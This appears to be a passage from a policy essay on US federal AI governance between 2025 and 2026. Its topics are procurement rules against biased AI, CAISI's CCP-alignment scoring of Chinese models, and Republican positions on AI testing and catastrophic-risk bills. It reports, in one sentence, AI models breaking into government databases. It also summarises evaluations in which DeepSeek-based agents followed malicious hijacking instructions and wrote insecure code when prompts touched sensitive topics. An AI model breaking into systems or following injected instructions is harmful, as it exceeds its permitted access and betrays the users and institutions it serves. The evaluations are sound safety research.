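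An agency that wants more assurance may ask the vendor which answers the model's filters block, or what the vendor's own bias tests found, such as tests using paired questions on political topics. It may also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That question would reveal the effects of Chinese censorship law, but its wording also covers European and US state law.

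Vought restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He set no federal test for bias and did not define an untruthful answer. He exempted work on general standards for testing AI, which is the kind of work NIST and CAISI do. He also exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions on the new contract terms in May. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

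Officials have to judge a model's answers mainly when a user complains. The agency must then decide whether the answer was untruthful or partisan, and it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vought also told agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material" to payment, so a vendor that knowingly lies about them could face a suit under the False Claims Act.

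### Is a purchasing condition different from guidance?

Trump defended the order as a choice about what the government buys. He wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models sold to private customers but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarize case files has good reason to want accurate summaries, and a developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract.

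The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS abroad, because the condition affected what they said outside the program. A developer could make a similar argument if officials used a contract to change what its chatbot told the public. The order does not require such a change, but many developers sell the same underlying model to everyone, so changes made for the government could also affect the public's version.

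At the signing, Trump also went beyond federal purchasing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quoted him encouraging "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in technology. He made no threat, so this was persuasion, but many of those companies hoped to sell to the government he led.

The order applies to fewer companies than the Generative AI Profile because it covers only those that sell to the government, but it has more force because those companies can lose a contract. Trump also named several political viewpoints that a model should avoid, which NIST had not done.

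Conservatives had attacked this use of purchasing before Trump adopted it through the same budget office Biden had used. Cruz, for example, attacked the Biden office's rule on buying AI. Vought also suggested that agencies ask about training steps that affect "factuality." This comes close to the reviews of input data that Cruz's 2024 amendment would have barred agencies from promoting, though agencies are not required to ask.

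An article from Brookings called Trump's view the "inverse" of Biden's. Biden wanted agencies to guard against AI that discriminates unlawfully, whereas Trump treated concern with equity as the source of bias. Both presidents used federal purchasing to promote their own view of what makes AI biased. Trump's defenders can fairly reply that a demand for accuracy is neutral on its face, and Vought's guidance is much closer to such a demand than the order is. But the order lists ideas that Trump considers suspect, and an official who must decide whether an answer about racism is accurate or dogmatic will find that list there.

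### How CAISI scored Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability or security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models.

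*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the test. CAISI asked 190 questions in English and Mandarin about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, on topics ranging from the Tiananmen Square massacre to China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. It ran the models on computers outside DeepSeek's control, so any slant came from the models and not from a filter in the company's app.

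In a later evaluation, CAISI called the result a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answer to a question agrees with. If CAISI listed four talking points for a question and the answer agreed with one, the score for that question would be 25%.

The table gives the September scores for DeepSeek's models. The scores for the two R1 versions come from Remler, and those for V3.1 come from Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

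| Model | Released | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 5% | 12% |

The American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%, so "four times as many" is a comparison of fairly small numbers. The language of the question also matters a great deal. The original R1 agreed with the party less often than any of the American models when asked in English, while R1-0528 agreed with about a quarter of the talking points when asked in Chinese.

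In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the earlier ones.

Remler compared them anyway and concluded that Chinese models were becoming more aligned with the party as they improved, but the scores do not show this. V3.1 came out after R1-0528 and scored less than half as high in Chinese. On the December questions, Kimi only matched R1-0528 in Chinese and scored lower in English. A 2026 commentary in Just Security extended the claim to "Mandarin, English, and other languages", although CAISI had found Kimi "relatively uncensored" outside Chinese.

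CAISI's next three evaluations of Chinese models reported no political scores. In May, CAISI (2026) measured the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) covered ability, resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. CNAS (2026) counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models and credited them together with finding "deep ideological alignment", but only the first two had measured it.

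### Who decides that an answer is inaccurate?

The score depends on CAISI's list of talking points. In its announcements, CAISI does not name who chose the talking points or who judged them inaccurate. In September it wrote only that it had built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

Some answers would be easy to judge, such as a denial of the Tiananmen killings, which is wrong whoever checks it. An answer that presents China's territorial claims as settled would be harder to judge, because the US government has its own positions on several of those disputes. "Misleading" is also a wider category than "false", since a true statement can mislead by leaving something out. Conservatives had objected to CISA's use of "malinformation" for the same reason.

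The test also measures errors in only one direction, so a false statement that made China look bad would not raise a model's score. That is reasonable in a test for CCP propaganda, but it means a low score does not show that a model is accurate or neutral about China.

The private testing company Vals AI has since run a similar test and been more open about its standpoint. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. He counted an answer as leaning toward China if, for example, it described the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". The models varied, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash, when asked whether China violates human rights, answered yes and listed documented abuses. Readers who do not share Ozerov's perspective can allow for it, and no federal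 official had to judge the answers.

### The security defense

CAISI's defenders regard foreign propaganda as a security matter. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates" its answers to match the party's propaganda, as Chinese law requires. Remler cites Chinese rules from 2023 that require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values". An American developer may give its chatbot a political slant by choice or by accident, but a rival government legally requires Chinese developers to do so, and American users may not know this.

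Remler also describes a test in which the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks that mentioned subjects the party probably considers sensitive. The model became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. Such flaws could harm a company even if it never asked a chatbot about politics.

These are good reasons for the government to study Chinese models. CAISI also published its findings openly and did not use them to order any company to change an answer, so its evaluations were not jawboning. But the same was true of NIST's Profile, and Cruz still argued that officials who define harmful content end up controlling it. By that reasoning, a federal list of misleading narratives about China should also worry conservatives, even if the first models it is used to criticize are Chinese.

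### Conservatives who criticize both parties

Some free-market conservatives have applied the objection to Republicans. In *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, written for the free-market group Digital Liberty in September 2025, Erwin said the government must not be allowed to jawbone language model developers. He praised the administration for taking steps to reverse Biden's pressure on companies, but added that Trump "will not let the practice die out completely". He gave no example. Missouri's attorney general had pressed AI companies that July, but he was a state official.

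Erwin also wanted NIST to include free speech in its standards. That could mean limiting what officials may ask of developers, which would address his complaint. But it could also mean measuring how freely a model discusses politics, in which case NIST would again be judging what models say.

Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), another free-market group, raised a related concern about Trump's later order on voluntary security tests. In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he warned that voluntary cooperation could become "an unofficial system of AI governance" and listed procurement among the ways the government already influences AI. His warning was about security and industrial policy, not speech, and it applies to an administration of either party.

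Cruz's position is mixed. He opposed jawboning by either party, and his staff wanted limits on CAISI. But according to Erwin, Cruz designed his 2025 legislative framework to put Trump's Action Plan into law, and that plan called for both the purchasing standards and the scoring of Chinese models. The framework was mostly broad principles, so it does not prove he supported either.

A consistent rule could justify much of what the administration did: officials may choose what they buy and expose foreign propaganda, but may not press American companies over what they tell the public. The same rule would have allowed the Profile, because NIST pressed no one to follow it. Trump's purchasing terms came with enforcement from the start, so a critic who called the Profile dangerous because someone might later enforce it should have objected to those terms too. Republicans who condemned the Profile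 and accepted the terms were therefore objecting mainly to particular judgments about race, climate and misinformation. Erwin objected more broadly, to jawboning by either party, but the administration still made political judgments of its own about AI.

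## Did the objections last once Republicans ran the center?

In 2024, conservatives could oppose AISI because they distrusted any federal office for testing AI or because they distrusted the Democrats who would run this one, and their votes did not show which. By 2026, Trump's appointees ran the renamed center and Republicans held both houses of Congress, so objections based on distrust of Democrats should have faded.

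### A unanimous vote for the center

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put the center into law. The vote was 29–0, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. Obernolte had introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a week earlier with three other Republicans, including Babin, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. It would change the office's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

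As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the center:

- sign voluntary agreements to test frontier models for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- evaluate models from foreign adversaries as well as American ones, and look for security flaws and "malign foreign activity";
- improve defenses against attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, copying it, or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards;
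- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and assess whether developers adopt them;
- compare American progress in AI with that of adversaries.

The center was already doing much of this. The duties do not include bias or misinformation, which Lutnick had also left off his list in 2025. However, the director could evaluate any AI system he considered relevant and take any other action he thought the center's work required. A later director could rely on those clauses to test chatbots for political slant.

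The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, double the center's budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending laws. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit of 15 on the technical experts the center could hire outside the usual federal pay rules. Roll Call reported that Babin supported more money too but did not want the funding level to "undermine future progress on the bill", though he did not say who might object.

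The committee's June 2026 vote shows less of a change than it seems to, because the same committee had approved Obernolte's earlier bill under a Republican majority in September 2024, while Biden was still president. Senators had led the opposition to AISI, and they had no vote on the committee. But the 2026 vote does show that the committee's Republicans didn't consider the center's founding by Biden's officials a reason to deny it a statute.

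### What the House bill did about the old complaints

Obernolte addressed the fear of regulation in his bill, which gives the center's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The section creating the center would expire after five years, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a company gave the center to regulate that company's related activities. In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, committee Republicans presented these limits as a way to preserve NIST's nonregulatory role.

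The ban on using companies' information does not cover the standards the center would publish. A state legislature or a federal purchasing office could still make those standards binding, as Cruz warned in 2025. The bill also allows the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should become a separate agency and what "additional authority" it should have. That clause would worry anyone who opposed AISI in 2024 because they feared a testing office would grow into a regulator.

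The bill as introduced contains no specific protection for speech. Officials could ask a developer to change a lawful answer without disclosing the request. Cruz's staff had recommended guardrails against this nine months earlier. Obernolte and Babin chose not to include any in their bill, which suggests that censorship was not a leading concern for them. The committee then adopted a substitute text from Obernolte and three amendments from Democrats, all by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

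Other parts of the bill conflict with complaints Cruz and Winfree made in 2024. The center would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, although Winfree had accused those companies of choosing their own regulators. The Commerce Secretary would report each year on staffing gaps and could recommend filling them with fellows and temporary staff from outside the government. Cruz had complained to Raimondo about such staff in July 2024. The director could also share information and exchange employees with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries, without approval from Congress. Cruz had wanted Congress to approve foreign agreements on regulating AI.

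The committee also approved two other bills that day on subjects Republicans had viewed with suspicion. One would direct NIST to support research and voluntary standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, which Lutnick had left out of the center's tasks. The other would have NIST improve how data centers measure their energy and water use, and only one Republican, Daniel Webster of Florida, opposed it. But Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to withdraw that bill if she proposed studying the effects on nearby communities, so committee Republicans apparently did not want NIST to go much further into environmental policy.

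### Cruz's alternative in 2025

Cruz published a plan for AI policy in September 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes five pillars and a first bill, the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product while the government relaxes some rules. Under Cruz's bill, the White House science office would coordinate agencies' decisions on waivers requested by AI companies, and Congress would receive regular reports. Cruz's office traced the idea to a 2016 British program for financial technology, so he did not object to every idea from British regulators.

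The SANDBOX Act was an alternative to regulation and would not have replaced AISI. AISI's guidance was voluntary, so companies needed no waiver from it, and granting a waiver would not establish whether a model can help build a weapon. Cruz's bill included safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety, but it would have agencies judge each application and would not create a central office to test frontier models.

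Cruz wanted a law because "executive orders alone aren't sufficient," as he said of Trump's AI policy. A year earlier, he had attacked the AISI bill for writing Biden's policy into law, and its sponsors had answered that a program without a statute could disappear under the next president. Cruz was now making a similar argument for a program he liked, so his earlier objection was to Biden's policy rather than to codification itself.

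Cruz also welcomed the support of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies and had signed both 2024 letters in favor of AISI. In 2024 he had treated industry support as a sign of regulatory capture. The council's support for both bills suggests that its members wanted predictable federal policy and perhaps fewer rules, but it is weak evidence about whether either bill would have protected them from competition.

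Cruz still made the charge of censorship while Republicans ran the center, but against foreign governments and the previous administration. At a Senate hearing that month, he said his legislation would counter "attempts by foreign governments to censor Americans", according to Steidler's *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement*. His staff published their report on Biden and CISA the same month.

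In remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *We Must Do Both*, he answered a question about AI's dangers by describing the Take It Down Act, his law on sexual images, and did not yet talk about catastrophe. He also repeated his argument that the United States should avoid Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" system.

### The talks on catastrophic risk

A year later Cruz was negotiating with Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic AI risk. The subject had become urgent after AI models broke into government databases, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several large AI companies called for slower development.

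The senators released no text, and the known details come from an unnamed Senate aide and lobbyists quoted in a Reuters story, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In mid-September the negotiators were considering four main provisions:

1. Developers would have a "duty of care", meaning that they must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the Commerce Secretary could ask them for proof.
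2. The secretary could send government auditors to test companies' products.
3. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe.
4. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

AISI never had powers like the first two, and the 2024 bill would not have granted them. If the reports are right, Cruz was prepared to consider giving Commerce officials far more power over AI companies than the office he had called "radical" ever had. The sources did not say which provisions he favored, and Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". A vague standard would leave officials with much of the discretion that Cruz had warned about, at least until courts defined the standard.

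Aides said the bill built on AI innovation and accountability legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz had attacked Thune's accountability bill in July 2024 as a threat to speech and competition, but two years later he was helping to write its successor. The new bill may have dropped the enforcement powers he disliked, but compulsory government audits would be more intrusive than the old bill's risk assessments.

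By mid-September, Cantwell had given the negotiators feedback but was not taking part in the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws. Her concerns became public that month in a post on X. Gold (2026) reported the post in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* but still considered the bill the most likely route to action in 2026. By September 29 the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) that without a bipartisan agreement any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, and said he was "frustrated by that."

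### Why Cruz blocked Warner's bill

Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Unanimous consent allows the Senate to pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, which ended the attempt, so other Republicans did not have to take a position.

Warner's board would have been a regulator, setting enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have had to let the board examine new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

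Cruz said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He made a similar argument in 2024, warning that "unelected bureaucrats" would oversee AI developers. That was a poor argument against AISI, which could not give developers orders, but it is much stronger against Warner's board, whose officials could.

How much judges would further limit officials depends on whether they become involved before or after a model is blocked. Companies can already challenge most federal regulators' decisions in court, and could probably have sued Warner's board. If a company had to sue after officials blocked its model, the model would stay off the market during the case. If officials had to persuade a judge first, the company could release the model unless the officials won. Requiring a judge's approval first would limit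 officials more, but the judge might have only days to decide a highly technical question. The Reuters report did not specify which arrangement would apply.

An early decision by a judge would also help with Cruz's older concern about speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor must either approve a film or go promptly to court and prove that the law allowed a ban. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for officials to hold back a model because they disliked its answers. The judge would still need technical evidence, and much of it would have to come from government testers, so Cruz's preferred system would depend on an office much like AISI.

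His other arguments in September 2026 were also familiar. He said federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". In 2025 he had complained that states were turning NIST's guidance into binding rules, and he now treated their laws as a reason for Congress to act. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. In 2024 he had claimed that regulation would drive innovation to China. His objection to acting "hastily or in a closed manner" was about procedure, and a sponsor could meet it by holding hearings.

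Cruz had clearly changed his view of catastrophic risk. In 2024 he had called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical", and he now told the Senate that he shared the concerns behind the recent warnings. The timing suggests that he changed his view more because of events than because his party ran the center. When he presented his light-touch framework in September 2025, Republicans had been running the center for eight months, but he was still describing AI's dangers in terms of fake sexual images, and the alarming incidents had not yet happened.

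It is harder to tell whether Cruz had stopped alleging censorship. In Roll Call's account of his speech, he does not accuse Warner's board of it or mention regulatory capture or Biden. But the reporters quoted only a few of his sentences, and he may have made those arguments elsewhere in the speech. His demand for judges also fits a continuing fear that officials would abuse their power over speech.

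### The White House accord

Trump was meeting technology executives while the Senate considered Warner's request. The meeting produced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he and the executives signed and which was published later on September 29, Roll Call reported. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed specific steps, which Congress or an agency might turn into law "over time". When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said the commitment provided for internal controls and internal and external review.

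The accord is voluntary, like AISI's agreements, but the president's view of government power differs from the one Cruz had defended. Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies already existed. He was rejecting new laws, including any new limits on how he used his existing powers. Cruz's complaint about unchecked discretion applies here, though his complaint about unelected bureaucrats does not, because the president is elected.

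Free-market critics had noticed this problem in June, when Trump issued an order asking developers for early access to their models. In comments published by CEI, Crews praised Trump for rejecting formal licensing but objected that officials would choose "trusted partners" and help coordinate how companies released their models. He warned against arrangements that "privilege selected firms". This repeated the 2024 argument about competition, this time against a Republican president. Crews's colleague Jessica Melugin thought the order left "plenty of room for future regulatory overreach".

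By December the arrangement had become firmer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also wrote that a Democratic bill requiring government approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalize what the administration was already doing. If so, Trump had informally moved close to a licensing system, the kind of outcome Crews had feared, even though his own order banned licensing.

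### Republicans who wanted more than voluntary tests

By then, several Republicans in Congress had gone well beyond anything in the 2024 AISI bill. The table shows the main Republican positions in 2026, as reported by Roll Call, Hashim and colleagues, and others.

| Republicans | Proposal | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, Johnson | Voluntary accord, no new law for now | The companies, with outside review |
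| Obernolte, Babin | H.R. 9363: voluntary tests by a center with its own statute | Developers choose whether to take part |
| Obernolte, Scott Franklin | FRONTIER Act: compulsory audits and incident reports | Private auditors certified by the center |
| Thune, Cruz | Draft with Klobuchar: duty of care and government audits | The Commerce Secretary, with a role for courts |
| Josh Hawley | Mandatory tests before release | The Energy Department, under his bill with a Democrat |
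| Nathaniel Moran | A "kill switch" in powerful models | The Department of Homeland Security could order shutdowns |
| Celeste Maloy | SAFE AI Act: government safety standards, evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |

Obernolte's two bills come closest to confirming what critics had predicted about AISI. H.R. 9363 would forbid the center to regulate, but the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced four weeks after the committee vote, would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. His plan with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also have the center certify the auditors whom large developers must hire, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A critic could say that Congress was making a voluntary testing office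 part of a compulsory system before passing the law to create that office. Obernolte could reply that he did this openly, in a separate bill that his colleagues could reject. He also made the requirements depend on a developer's size, which reduces the burden on small firms.

Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, argued for writing AI testing into law. He told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was testing models informally, but wanted "a little more process around it" to make sure that the tests continued. Young and Cantwell had wanted a statute for AISI for much the same reason. Hawley, however, wanted the Energy Department to run the tests, and in a September op-ed he called for making them compulsory on national security grounds.

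Some social conservatives had distrusted the AI industry long before the alarms of 2026. In January 2025, 33 conservative intellectuals published a manifesto calling for extensive regulation of AI. According to Steidler, who sided with him, Thierer replied that it would give unnamed elites more control over the economy and culture. In September 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, joined liberal and consumer groups in a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signers asked Congress to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, and to let states go further. Winfree had also warned against letting technology companies choose their own rules, but he had concluded that Congress should reject the institute, while the signers wanted a stronger regulator.

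### Where the bills stood in December

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. As of August, the latest action on H.R. 9363 was the committee vote, and there is no sign that the full House has voted since. As far as the public record shows, Warner's bill did not return to the Senate floor after Cruz objected. Cruz had hoped for a committee vote after the election, but there is no public sign that he held one or introduced the bill. In October, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

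On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all with Democratic sponsors: the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft; a bill by Adam Schiff of California; and Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Maloy, a Utah congresswoman, was the only Republican backing any of them. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not joined her bill. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Cruz had insisted that a federal law deal with those state laws, so this disagreement alone could prevent a compromise.

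The parties' incentives have also reversed since December 2024, when Republicans could let the AISI bill die because they were about to take power. Democrats will retake Congress in January 2027 and can expect better terms if they wait. But Trump will still be president, and in September he suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.
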